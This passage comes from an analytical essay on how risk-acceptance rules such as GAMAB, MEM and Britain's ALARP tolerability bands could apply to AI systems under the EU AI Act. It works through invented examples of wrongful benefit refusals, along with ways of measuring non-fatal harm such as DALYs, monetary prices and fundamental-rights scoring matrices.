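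This contrast is only partial, because MEM's background death rate also includes deaths caused by negligence. Accidents are the most frequent cause of death among children over the age of one in Germany and Europe, as Kahl, Dortschy and Ellsäßer (2007) note in a survey of injuries among children and adolescents. Some of those accidents happen because somebody drove too fast or left a pool unfenced. On Haugen and Rausand's definition, which counts only deaths connected with technology, negligence may account for a good deal of the background rate. A background rate based on illness alone is possible in principle, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for discrimination.

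For wrongful refusals, the background rate could be the rate at which careful people with enough time and complete files still make mistakes. Most of us do not regard an honest mistake as an injustice, provided that somebody corrects it. To measure this rate, an office could have experienced staff decide a sample of claims twice, with a third person resolving disagreements, and count how often a careful decision still turns out wrong. If the rate were 0.5% (an invented figure), a limit of one twentieth would be 0.025%. An office would not get a looser limit because it makes many mistakes in its ordinary work. This method requires a way of establishing the right answer, which exists for pension entitlement much more than for university admission.

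MEM sets the limit at a small fraction of the background rate because deaths from train crashes add to deaths from illness. The benefits system takes over decisions that caseworkers used to make, so its mistakes replace theirs. A limit equal to the error rate of careful people, 0.5%, would therefore make more sense than a twentieth of it. That limit would compare the system with good existing practice, which makes it a stricter form of GAMAB.

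MEM's logic fits better where an AI system adds new harm. For example, software that searches benefit records for signs of fraud may flag people whom nobody would otherwise have suspected, so each false accusation is an additional one. A rule that lets the software add very little to any one person's risk is appealing here, and it protects people whose high risk would be hidden by an average. But there is no natural rate of false accusation from which to calculate "very little", so somebody would have to choose the number and defend it directly.

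### One allowance for all the systems in a person's life

Dividing an allowance among systems may be the part of MEM most worth keeping. GAMAB covers one replacement at a time, and Article 9 of the AI Act covers the residual risk of a provider's own system. But in one year a person may deal with software that sorts her job application, scores her credit, checks her benefit claim and sets her insurance premium. Suppose each system makes one decision about her a year and has a 0.2% chance of wrongly refusing her, independently of the others. Her chance of at least one wrongful refusal is then 3.9% with 20 such systems and 11.3% with 60. These numbers are invented, but with any fixed allowance per system, her overall risk will grow in the same way as systems are added.

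To prevent that, the allowance has to be set per person and divided among the systems she faces. If she may suffer at most 0.04 wrongful refusals a year on average, each system is allowed 0.002 if there are 20 and 0.00067 if there are 60. This would keep MEM's protection against accumulation and improve on the original, which divides by 20 however many machines people live with. It would also help those who need it most. Someone who rents her home and depends on benefits probably faces more automated checks than a well-paid homeowner, so an equal cap on each system would leave her with a larger total risk.

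The first difficulty is deciding what counts as one system. Knochenhauer and colleagues treat railways as a whole as one of the 20 systems, while Bianco and colleagues describe comparing the risk from a single hazard with the limit. A railway with ten hazards, each just under 10⁻⁵, would pass every comparison, yet its total risk would be almost ten times the limit. A bank could get around the limit in the same way by splitting its credit software into five products. Whenever a new system arrived, somebody would also have to tell existing providers to reduce their errors or refuse the new system, even if it did more good than those already in use.

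Harms other than deaths are also hard to add up. A refused bus pass and a refused disability pension cannot each count as one, as two deaths can, and a second refusal may hurt more than the first. An applicant turned down by one bank can try another, but if all the banks use the same credit model, they may all turn her down for the same mistaken reason. The average number of refusals per person can then be no higher than before, but the refusals fall on a few people who have nowhere else to go. Privacy losses are hard to add up too, since two harmless-looking records can together reveal something that neither reveals alone.

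There are even fewer risk figures to add up for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes, developers mostly set acceptance criteria as capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they must apply particular safeguards. Knowing that two models are below their thresholds does not tell us how much risk each one poses to the same person, so we cannot add those risks together.

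Enforcing an allowance for each person across the whole economy would also require a record of every system that makes decisions about her and every mistake it makes, which would itself seriously invade her privacy. A welfare agency that runs six AI systems could enforce an allowance across them more easily because it already holds the claimants' files. It could count each claimant's wrongful refusals and false accusations across all six, publish how many people were wronged more than once, and require any new system to fit within the existing total. The agency would still need a way to choose that total, and would eventually have to weigh the benefit of preventing another mistake against the cost.

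## Tolerability bands and the duty to reduce risk further

Under GAMAB and MEM, makers may stop reducing a system's risk once the system meets the limit. The British rule also has a limit, but makers whose system meets it usually still have a duty to reduce the risk further.

### Three bands

The bands grew out of a debate about nuclear power. In 1986, after a public inquiry into the planned Sizewell B reactor, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power stations is tolerable. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. It published risk figures because it thought that the people who bear a risk should have a say in whether it is tolerable, although many experts believed that ordinary people could not follow such figures or did not want to see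 them. In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* presented the same framework as applicable, in principle, to any hazard.

In the top band, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, and the activity must change or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. An employer must meet this limit even if doing so puts it out of business. In the middle band, people tolerate a risk for benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided those responsible assess it properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically. Risks in the bottom band are about as small as those people ignore in daily life. Regulators seldom ask for more there, although the legal duty to take reasonably practicable measures still applies.

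| Boundary | Yearly risk of death for one person |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable above this, for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable above this, for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below this, for both | 1 in 1,000,000 |

MEM's limit of 1 in 100,000 falls inside the middle band. A railway that only just passed MEM would be well under the British upper limit for the public, but its operator would still have to look for reasonable ways to make it safer.

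HSE based its figure for workers on the most dangerous ordinary jobs. About 1 in 1,000 was the highest risk that any large group of British workers normally accepted, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots exceeded it. For the public, HSE divided this figure by ten, which happened to give roughly the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The upper limits therefore rest on much the same idea as GAMAB, that the risks people have already tolerated are a guide to what they may be asked to tolerate.

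HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death in construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. Risks below the lower boundary can still need action. Gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Britain, a broadly acceptable rate, but some landlords were skipping safety checks to save money, which put their tenants at risk. HSE responded with firm enforcement. An assessor who looked only at the benefits office's average error rate would miss any similar concentration of risk in one group.

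HSE gives these figures only for risks of death, and as guidelines to be read with common sense. A separate criterion covers accidents that kill many people at once. Three bands still make sense for wrongful refusals or lost privacy, but HSE's figures do not show where the boundaries between them lie.

### What "reasonably practicable" means

The test for the middle band predates the bands and comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death. The Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". According to the passage in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the mine owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner could leave a measure out only by showing that the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under another passage HSE quotes from the judgment,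 cost should have less weight the greater the risk.

This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis in two ways. A measure that costs somewhat more than it is worth is still compulsory, and the person who wants to leave it out has to prove the case for doing so. The duty is now in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, and regulators still work with it. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, from Britain's nuclear regulator, refers to it, and ORR's *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025) explains how the rail regulator applies it. (SFAIRP, "so far as is reasonably practicable", is the legal wording for what engineers call ALARP.)

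HSE also restricts what may count as a cost. A struggling firm has the same duty as a rich one, because whether the employer can afford a measure is irrelevant. If a measure also saves the employer money, for example on replacing damaged equipment, HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* requires the saving to be subtracted from the cost.

The courts have never fixed a number for when costs are in "gross" disproportion to benefits. In 1992 HSE wrote that neither regulators nor industry wanted one, since both saw drawbacks in regulating by arbitrary figures. HSE still has no algorithm for it, but some of its inspectors use rules of thumb that go back to a submission to the Sizewell B inquiry. Under these rules, costs may be up to three times the benefits for workers before the disproportion is gross. For the public, the factor is 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high.

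Most decisions don't involve a calculation. HSE expects employers to follow recognised good practice as a minimum, whatever their own estimate of the risk. If good practice calls for a guard on a machine, the employer must fit one even if the machine runs for only five minutes a day. This works less well for new hazards, because good practice may not exist yet.

### A measure that costs 900,000 euros

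As a formula, a duty holder may refuse a safety measure only if

C / B > D

where C is the net cost of the measure, B is the value in money of the harm it averts, and D is the disproportion factor. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* uses this comparison, and D rises with the risk. Plain cost-benefit analysis is the special case in which D is 1.

The AI system at the invented benefits office wrongly refuses 3,000 claimants a year. The numbers that follow are also invented, except the factors of 2 and 10. The office could have a caseworker check every refusal, which would cost 900,000 euros a year and prevent 1,000 wrongful refusals. If each wrongful refusal does 300 euros of harm, the checks avert 300,000 euros of harm, and C / B is 3.

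The check fails a plain cost-benefit test because the office would spend three euros to avert one euro of harm. With a factor of 2, the office would have to spend up to 600,000 euros, so it could still refuse the check. A factor of 10, which applies near the upper limit, raises that amount to 3 million euros and makes the check compulsory.

The duty ends when a measure costs more than the harm it would avert multiplied by the chosen factor. Suppose a second check by a senior caseworker would cost another 900,000 euros but catch only 200 more mistakes. The cost would be 15 times the 60,000 euros of harm averted, so the office may refuse the check even with a factor of 10.

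The price of 300 euros put on a wrongful refusal matters as much as the factor. The first check is compulsory at any price of at least 90 euros if the factor is 10, but only from 900 euros if the factor is 1. Someone free to choose both the price and the factor could therefore reach either answer.

A factor that rises with risk has one large advantage over GAMAB, which counted every wrongful refusal equally. In the earlier example, the AI system wrongly refused 20% of a minority and 1.1% of everyone else. If the upper limit were 25%, the minority would be near the top of the tolerable band and the majority near the bottom. With each wrongful refusal valued at 300 euros, the office would have to spend up to 3,000 euros to prevent one for a minority claimant but only up to 600 for anyone else, so the money would go first to the people at greatest risk. If the upper limit were 10%, the office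 would have to bring the minority's rate down at any cost or stop using the system for their claims.

The factor is harder to justify than it looks, because the office's money presumably comes from a public budget, and 900,000 euros might avert more than 300,000 euros' worth of harm elsewhere, perhaps by paying for advice centres that help people to appeal. HSE argues that the law requires people to err on the side of safety, and that more uncertain or more serious hazards deserve more caution. This argument is more persuasive when a company would otherwise keep the money as profit than when a public office would spend it on other claimants.

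### The AI Act's tiers as bands

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into tiers that look much like HSE's bands. Article 5 bans some practices, such as social scoring. High-risk uses may go ahead if providers control the risks, roughly as in the tolerable band. Chatbots mostly only have to tell people they are talking to a machine, and the great majority of other systems face no new requirements, much like a broadly acceptable risk. If the tiers are bands, Article 9 looks like the ALARP duty for the middle one, and a provider must keep reducing risk until the next step would be grossly disproportionate.

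The comparison works best for the top band, because HSE's unacceptable region also includes bans on whole kinds of activity. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because nobody could be confident of containing it. It also banned people under 18 from certain work with lead, for which HSE cites society's ethical concerns. Neither ban depended on comparing a death rate with 1 in 1,000, just as the ban on social scoring doesn't depend on an error rate.

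The comparison is weaker in the lower bands. HSE assigns a risk to a band by its size, so better safeguards can move it to a lower one. The AI Act mostly classifies a system by its purpose, before anyone has measured its risk. It exempts some systems in the listed areas, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but a low error rate alone does not take a system out of the high-risk tier.

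The tiers also lack the line that protects people most in the British scheme, the upper limit of the tolerable band. A system that wrongly refuses 3% of claimants and one that wrongly refuses 40% are both high-risk, so both fall in the tolerable band and the Act permits both in principle. Only the requirement in Article 9(5) that residual risk be "judged to be acceptable" could keep the second one off the market.

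### How far Article 9(5) goes

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued that this was unworkable because a developer can always add one more safeguard. They based their case partly on medical device regulation. In 2010, the Commission objected to an international standard that treated the same phrase as equivalent to ALARP. The standard's European version then required manufacturers to reduce risks "without there being room for economic considerations".

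Manufacturers still considered costs, and some consultants advised clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. The bodies that certify medical devices reported confusion about where risk reduction should end. In practice, evidence of "state of the art" safeguards came to count as proof that a manufacturer had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought the same would happen with AI, and that large technology companies would then largely decide what the state of the art was. They pointed to Google, which had just announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted to keep up with OpenAI.

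They preferred an approach based on reasonableness, as in negligence law, where a court considers how likely and severe a harm is, what precautions cost, and how much they would reduce the activity's usefulness. For example, a speed limit of 5 km per hour would save lives, but hardly anyone thinks it reasonable. They supported European Parliament amendments that moved towards a reasonableness approach, and suggested ALARP as a possible compromise because it takes costs into account while still favouring safety.

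Lawmakers took only part of this advice. They dropped "as far as possible" and adopted Parliament's phrase about technical feasibility. Parliament had also proposed that residual risk be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and that risk management measures be weighed against a system's potential benefits, but Article 9(5) includes neither change. The final text can support at least three stopping points, which lead to different decisions about the two checks in the benefits office.

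| Stopping point | First check (ratio 3) | Second check (ratio 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cost-benefit analysis | May refuse | May refuse |
| ALARP with a factor of 10 | Must carry out | May refuse |
| Technical feasibility, ignoring cost | Must carry out | Must carry out |

The economic case for plain cost-benefit analysis begins with lawmakers' removal of the phrase "as far as possible", which they could have kept if they had wanted providers to ignore costs. Since the Act does not define "acceptable", negligence law can supply a meaning, under which a provider should take precautions as long as each extra euro averts at least a euro of harm. A stricter rule would waste resources and might keep useful systems off the market, and one of the Act's stated aims is to support innovation.

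This argument shows at most that cost is relevant. ALARP also takes cost into account, so dropping the old phrase gives no reason to prefer a factor of 1 to a factor of 10. The replacement wording doesn't help much either, because having a caseworker check every refusal is technically feasible whatever it costs. Supporters of the economic reading can fairly reply that Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate. But an English court would say that a reasonable employer sometimes spends three euros to avert one euro of harm.

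Some who favour the economic reading would add a second step, in which the provider compares the remaining risk with the usefulness of the whole system. AI in a medical device could then carry more risk than AI in a pleasure boat. The legal scholar Martin Ebers objects that the Act leaves no room for this step, because it regulates the risks of AI systems and takes little direct account of their benefits. He seems to be right about the text, since the EU's rules on medical devices explicitly mention the balance of benefit and risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had already noticed that the proposed AI Act left it out.

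British practice also separates the two steps. HSE wrote in its 1992 guidance that a safety regulator should ask only whether making a nuclear power station safer is worth the extra money, not whether the station's benefits outweigh its costs. Parliament and public inquiries can deal with that question. A provider that weighed its product's benefits to society against the harm to claimants would be answering a political question in which it has a financial interest.

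ALARP probably fits the final wording better than either alternative. Under ALARP, a provider should take every feasible measure unless it has a strong reason not to, so the words "technically feasible" have some effect without requiring unlimited spending. But a court could read the article differently once the rules apply.

### An upper limit for harm that is not death

ALARP needs an upper limit, partly to rule out the worst systems and partly because the disproportion factor depends on how close a risk is to that limit. HSE's method for workers would be a poor way to set one for wrongful refusals. Miners and construction workers earned wages for the risks they took, and many had trade unions to bargain for them, but claimants get nothing in return for a high chance of a mistake. The worst error rate they have put up with reflects their lack of power more than what is tolerable.

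Limits on workplace chemicals are a better model. In 2001, Britain had two kinds of limit on harmful substances in the air workers breathed. Neither referred to a probability of death, but HSE fitted both into its bands. Exposure above a "maximum exposure limit" was intolerable, and employers had to keep exposure as far below it as was reasonably practicable. An "occupational exposure standard" marked a level at which, on current knowledge, breathing a substance day after day posed minimal risk to health, so it lay in or near the broadly acceptable band.

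Officials based a maximum exposure limit on what was reasonably practicable in the kind of work where exposure was hardest to control. An authority could do the same for benefits software. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the office with the most complicated cases could reduce wrongful refusals to 2% in every group by following good practice. The authority would make 2% the upper limit for all offices, and those with easier cases would have to do better. The AI system in the example, at 3% overall and 20% for the minority, would exceed that limit.

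This avoids a problem with GAMAB, because an office that has treated people badly does not get a looser limit. But if even the best office wrongly refused 15% of claimants, a limit based on what is practicable would permit that rate, and someone would still have to ask whether the office should automate these decisions at all. Some harms, such as secretly filming a street, also have nothing like a dose or an error rate to limit. Rights lawyers would instead ask whether the filming is proportionate, a test that a later section covers.

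An assessor also has to know roughly how large a risk is before placing it in a band, which may not be possible for some AI systems. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, attributes the difficulty to the lack of clear specifications for how AI systems should behave and the opacity of their decisions, which together make hazards very hard to analyse. An office can estimate its rate of wrongful refusals by rechecking a sample of cases, but it can't use this method to estimate the rate of a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

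### Who should set the limit and the price

Under the draft European standard, providers write their own criteria, which gives commercial providers an incentive to set lenient ones. In an invented example, a provider could prevent 1,000 wrongful refusals a year by spending 900,000 euros a year on better data. Each refusal harms a claimant by 300 euros but costs the provider only 20 euros in complaints, so the measure would save the provider 20,000 euros. If the provider could also choose the criteria, it might set the upper limit at 25%, price a refusal at 50 euros and use a factor of 2. It would then not have to spend more than 100,000 euros to prevent 1,000 refusals, and it could still document that it had applied ALARP.

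Norway's offshore petroleum industry has faced this problem for years, because companies there set many of their own risk acceptance criteria. Aven, whose doubts about fixed limits were discussed under MEM, and his colleague Abrahamsen have argued that authorities should set the criteria instead. In *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?*, Ersdal summarised an evaluation by consultants for Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority, where he worked. The evaluation concluded that weak criteria are the right choice for a business. An accident often harms society more than the company, so society wants more safety than the company has reason to pay for.

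This is mainly an argument about incentives, and Ersdal does not count how many companies chose weak limits. He does report that many risk analyses compared a platform with criteria it was clearly going to meet, when engineers could have used the analyses to find improvements. We would expect this if the criteria were undemanding, but it could also mean that the platforms were very safe.

According to the same evaluation, ALARP works only if someone is really trying to find good safety measures, but in practice companies often presented cost-benefit calculations instead. An AI provider can also satisfy the formula by considering few measures, or only expensive ones. If the benefits office never considers rechecking just the borderline refusals, which might catch most of the mistakes for a fraction of the price, applying the formula will not reveal the omission.

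Giving the job to an authority also has difficulties. Regulators depend on industry for cost estimates, and HSE warned in 1992 that these may well be exaggerated, though a regulator can pay independent specialists to check them. A single limit may not suit every use, and officials may leave it in place for too long, as happened with MEM's figure from the 1980s. Norway's regulator, now called Havtil, later published a comparison of four ways to regulate risk acceptance criteria, from leaving most of the choice to companies to imposing more detailed requirements, and each had advantages and disadvantages.

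An authority could sensibly set the upper limit, the price of harm and a minimum factor for each sector, and leave providers to find and assess the measures. Providers know their systems better than any regulator does, but that gives them no special insight into how much harm a claimant should have to bear. Providers would also have to publish the measures they rejected, with the costs, so that a regulator or a claimants' organisation could challenge the figures or suggest a cheaper measure.

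The European standards bodies may not be the right authority. Fraser and Bello y Villarino observe that people from the technology industry dominate such bodies, which have little experience with human rights. They want regulators to guide decisions about acceptable risk and affected people to have a real say in them. They also note that the European Commission could issue its own specifications if the standards fall short. The committees that set British exposure limits are a useful precedent. Scientists on one committee assessed the evidence on health, a second committee weighed health against cost, and both committees included representatives of employers and employees. The public could comment on a proposed limit before the Health and Safety Commission, the body above HSE, approved it.

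Who sets the limit also affects how courts should later review a provider's decision. One proposal, borrowed from company law, is that courts should examine how carefully the provider made the decision, not how it turned out, because people who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. That would be fair to a provider that had worked within a public limit. But if the provider had set the limit itself, the court would be checking only that it had followed its own rules with care.

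Setting a price on harm may be an authority's hardest task. For deaths, HSE adopted the transport ministry's figure for road schemes, about 1 million pounds at 2001 prices. The figure meant that an average person would pay about 10 pounds to reduce their own risk of death by one in 100,000, and was not meant as the value of a life. HSE doubled it for deaths from cancer, on the view that people would pay more to avoid them. An authority for benefits software would need to price a month without income, a leaked medical file and the humiliation of a false fraud accusation on the same scale.

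## Measuring harm that does not kill

All three rules compare amounts of harm, so each needs a unit of measurement. For fatal harm, the obvious unit is a death. Candidate units for other harms come from railways, medicine, economics and law, but each unit leaves something out.

### Injuries as fractions of a death

British railways count deaths and injuries together in a unit called "fatalities and weighted injuries". The industry's Rail Safety and Standards Board publishes the weights in its glossary, *GB mainline railway*, and the regulator, ORR, uses the index to track actual harm.

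| Harm | Number that equals one death |
|---|---|
| "Specified" injury to a worker, such as a broken leg or an amputation | 8 |
| Injury that sends a passenger or bystander from the scene to hospital | 40 |
| Injury or shock that keeps a worker off normal duties for over seven days | 100 |
| Any other injury or shock | 1,000 |

In an invented year with 2 deaths, 16 specified injuries and 1,000 bruises, the total is 2 + 2 + 1, or 5.

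The categories are so broad that a worker's broken wrist weighs as much as a lost arm. ORR's *Rail Safety Quality and methodology report* (2024) confirms that only workforce injuries count as specified injuries, so a passenger who loses a leg belongs in the hospital row, at a fifth of the weight of the same injury to a worker. This may have little effect on national totals, since many passengers who go to hospital are not badly hurt, but it would matter a good deal to someone choosing between a measure that protects passengers and one that protects staff.

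The weights also change. Until January 2021, a passenger who saw a train kill someone counted as 1/200 of a death, and now counts as 1/1,000. The main reason for the revision was to match the injury categories in current reporting regulations, according to RSSB's *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021). The industry's database keeps both sets of weights so that old reports still work (Chenneour-Adams, *RIDDOR 2013 Injury definitions*), which means one casualty can have two scores.

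There is rough agreement on how to weight serious injuries. The European Union (2009) counts one as a tenth of a death in its rail statistics, close to the British figure of an eighth. An engineer could use either figure for a surgical robot. Psychological harm gets some weight through the shock category, but only if the person was involved in or witnessed an event. A driver who misses eight days of work counts the same as one who misses eight months. No category covers a wrongful refusal.

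### Years of healthy life

Health researchers use a unit that does take account of duration. One disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, is a lost year of healthy life:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (cases × duration in years × disability weight)

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. The Global Burden of Disease study, an international research project, derives its weights from surveys in which respondents read descriptions of two people and choose the healthier one. Moderate depression has a weight of about 0.4 in the study.

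The AI system in the invented benefits office wrongly refuses 3,000 claimants a year. If one in 20 of them becomes moderately depressed for six months, the loss is 150 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 30 DALYs, where 0.4 is the disability weight for moderate depression. The death of one 40-year-old woman who could have expected to live another 45 years counts as 45 DALYs.

DALYs can include psychological harm and account for how long it lasts, but only when it amounts to ill health. The other 2,850 claimants add nothing to the total, although they lost money they were entitled to and many were probably angry or humiliated. A camera that secretly films a street also adds nothing, as long as nobody falls ill over it. The surveys are about health, and DALYs are a reasonable measure of that.

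DALYs count a death at age 80 as far less harm than a death at age 10. MEM gives both people the same protection, so switching its unit from deaths to DALYs would change the rule's standard of fairness.

### Money

HSE's price for preventing a death reflects what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, and researchers have also asked what people would pay to avoid milder harms. REF's *Valuing health and safety benefits*, from Britain's national assessment of university research, lists £7 to £30 for avoiding a day of breathing discomfort and roughly £7,300 to £14,300 for avoiding a hospital admission for a respiratory illness. *Directive (EU) 2016/798 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), on railway safety, adds economic costs, including medical care, police work and lost production, to willingness to pay.

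Even the best-established prices involve some judgement. *Assessment of the Value for Preventing a Fatality (VPF) (T616 Report)* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010) describes how RSSB chose a value for preventing a death on the railway. RSSB considered ethical issues as well as survey evidence and settled on the figure for roads.

Money can be used to measure any harm, including a wrongful refusal, because a survey can record how much people would pay to avoid it. But claimants with no money to spare can offer very little, so the people who need the benefit most would report the lowest amounts. Averaging over the whole population reduces this problem, but respondents would still be asked to buy something the office already owes them. Asking how much they would accept to give it up seems more appropriate, and usually produces much higher answers.

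Prices from different surveys may also be inconsistent with each other. When people trade travel time directly against safety, they do so at a different rate from the one implied by the money values they put on each.

Court awards are another source of prices for harm, including harm that no hospital would record. *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) describes several data protection rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. Claimants can be compensated for non-material damage without showing that it reached a minimum level of seriousness, and fear that one's data will be misused can count as damage. The court has also held that physical injury is not by its nature more serious than non-material damage.

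Awards go only to people who discover what happened, sue and prove damage. A passer-by who never learns about a hidden camera receives nothing, so if harm were measured by awards, the harm from well-hidden surveillance would be valued at zero.

### Scales for interferences with rights

Malgieri and Santos try to avoid this by measuring the interference itself, which they place on a spectrum. In their privacy example, staring at someone in a crowd is a slight interference and filming her there is more serious. Filming her in her living room through an open window is worse, and filming her in the toilet is among the worst. Most people would accept that order but couldn't say how many times worse filming someone is than staring at her.

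They propose three groups of criteria, each of which an assessor rates low, medium or high:

- **Legal seriousness:** how the law itself ranks the breach (for example, through higher maximum fines), how long it lasts, how widely it extends, whether anyone can reverse it, and how many other rules it breaks.
- **Perceived seriousness:** how society, the affected groups and the affected individuals see it.
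- **Consequences in people's lives:** lost money, time, health, opportunities and social standing, the number of people affected, and how far anyone can repair the damage.

For a wrongful refusal, an assessor might rate the financial consequences high and the geographical extent low. Malgieri and Santos offer no formula for combining such ratings because they think severity depends on the whole situation and requires human judgement. They also show that counting the legal provisions a firm has broken can mislead. A firm that fails to tell people they can withdraw consent breaks at least four provisions of EU data protection law, but all four protect the same thing.

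The cost of this caution is that two careful assessors can rate every criterion identically and still disagree about the overall severity. Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, accept the opposite risk and calculate. Their matrix has a row for each of the 50 rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Assessors score the intensity of the harm, the effort needed to repair it and the likelihood of an error from 1 to 10. Once the system is running, they add a "robustness" score that rises as accuracy falls. Then

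severity = (intensity + effort) / 2

probability = (likelihood + robustness) / 2

impact = severity × probability

The impact makes up 70% of a right's final score, and a questionnaire about the system makes up the other 30%. A score below 50 passes, one from 50 up to 75 requires mitigation, and at 75 or above the developer has to rethink the system. Cosentini and colleagues call the 30/70 weights arbitrary and the thresholds a starting point.

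### Recalculating a loan refusal

The paper demonstrates the matrix on LoanLens, a fictitious system that advises a bank's staff on loan applications. The harm is a wrongly refused loan. For the right to family and professional life, the scores after release are 8 for intensity, 2 for effort, 1 for likelihood and 2 for robustness. Severity is therefore 5 and probability 1.5, which makes the impact 7.5. The paper gives 6.75, as does MediaLaws' *Pre-Deployment Matrix*, a separate copy of the completed tables. With the correct figure, the final score rises from 17.03 to 17.55.

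That slip doesn't change the result, since the threshold is 50. The assumptions behind the correct arithmetic matter more. For human dignity, LoanLens has an intensity score of 10, meaning profound and possibly irreversible harm, and an effort score of 2, meaning trivial repairs. It is odd for one harm to be both. Averaging the scores gives a severity of 6, which assumes that easy repair can offset much of a profound harm.

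Averaging also assumes that the steps on the two scales are equal in size. An invented harm that scores 7 for intensity and 6 for effort averages 6.5, which puts it above dignity, at 6. But the scores only record which level is worse than which, so an assessor could equally well have numbered the top level of intensity, where dignity sits, 20 instead of 10. Dignity would then average 11 and rank above the invented harm, although neither harm has changed.

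Multiplying the scores makes a further assumption, that a likelihood of 10 is ten times a likelihood of 1, when "almost certain" may be thousands of times more probable than "rare". In LoanLens, the likelihood score of 1 practically decides the outcome. If the system's accuracy fell from 80% to zero, the robustness score would go from 2 to 10 and the impact on dignity from 9 to 33, but the final score would be only 35.4, which still passes. A sensible assessor would also raise the likelihood and change some questionnaire answers, but she would have to notice the problem herself.

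Cosentini and colleagues justify the low scores by pointing to the bank's human oversight. Oversight lowers the effort score, the likelihood score and part of the questionnaire, so it is counted three times. The choice of rights is also debatable. The example covers nine, including the right to marry, but leaves out non-discrimination, even though the same assessment lists women, foreigners and people with disabilities as groups that algorithmic bias might affect.

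The matrix has no total across rights, and this feature is worth keeping. It means that a single refused loan does not count nine times and that nobody has to decide how much dignity equals how much property.

### Whether a total means anything

Some people think no such total could be meaningful. Malgieri and Santos describe a basic disagreement between business scholars who believe anything can be quantified and human rights scholars who are reluctant to try. They worry that quantification favours harms that already come with numbers, mostly financial and medical ones.

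The philosophical argument is that adding two harms requires an exchange rate between them, and any rate depends on somebody's values. A grocer can add apples to pears by weight because both have weight, but poverty and being watched do not seem to be amounts of the same thing. Well-being, the obvious common measure, may not cover both, because surveillance that a person never discovers may leave her well-being unchanged. A person who fears the state will set the rate differently from a person who fears hunger, and neither is mistaken. If the total changes with the rate, it reflects the values of the person who chose the rate rather than the amount of harm.

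The usual reply is that decisions imply exchange rates even when nobody states them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the benefits office can buy a new version of its software that reads every claimant's bank transactions. Wrongful refusals would fall from 3,000 to 2,000 a year, and the software would monitor 100,000 people. An office that buys it to reduce wrongful refusals acts as if preventing one were worth monitoring 100 people, and an office that declines acts as if it were not.

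This reply seems right, but a purchase shows only that the office would accept monitoring at least 100 people to prevent one refusal, not the exact rate. The implied rate may also be a bad one. If the office declines because the law forbids the monitoring, its decision implies no rate. The next section covers whether the law lets anyone trade one right against another. The reply is most useful for exposing inconsistency. If an office makes the purchase but later decides that monitoring 50 people is too much to prevent one refusal, it should reconsider at least one of the two decisions.

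The argument against totals is also weak where it moves from "no rate is neutral" to "every total is arbitrary". Hardly anyone would defend a rate at which one glance at a bank statement outweighs a month without income. People with very different values can rule out most rates, and the remaining range may be narrow enough to decide some cases.

If we price each wrongful refusal at 300 euros, as in the ALARP example, the benefit of the bank-records software is 300,000 euros a year, or 3 euros for each of the 100,000 claimants. The software therefore does more harm than good if a year of monitoring harms the average claimant by more than 3 euros. Whether it does is the right question to argue about. Many people would want far more than that for a year of their bank records, though others would point out that claimants often have to hand over statements anyway.

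Measuring in DALYs would hide the disagreement. If one in 20 refusals causes a case of depression, the software prevents 50 cases, or 10 DALYs, while the monitoring adds no DALYs unless it makes people ill. An office that chose this unit would approve almost any amount of surveillance. The rail weights cover neither harm, so the office could not use them to decide. With the rights matrix, it would score privacy and social security in separate rows, and both might pass without anyone comparing the gain with the loss.

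### What an ordering can settle

GAMAB still works in some cases if people can agree only on which harms are worse than others. Assessors can rank the harms from worst to mildest and, at each level, count the harms that are at least that bad. If none of these counts is higher under the new system than under the old one, then for any severity scores that respect the ranking, total harm has not increased.

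Suppose another version of the software reduces wrongful refusals from 3,000 to 2,000 but pays 800 other claimants a month late. Refusals and delays together total 2,800, which is still fewer than the original 3,000 refusals. If a delay is no worse than a refusal, this version does less harm overall. The same reasoning does not work for the bank-records version, because refusals and cases of monitoring together rise from 3,000 to 102,000. That version might still do less harm, but deciding this under GAMAB requires an exchange rate between refusals and monitoring.

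Applying MEM to harms other than death requires more than ranking them by severity. An engineer who knows that a refusal is less bad than a death still cannot work out how many refusals are acceptable under MEM.

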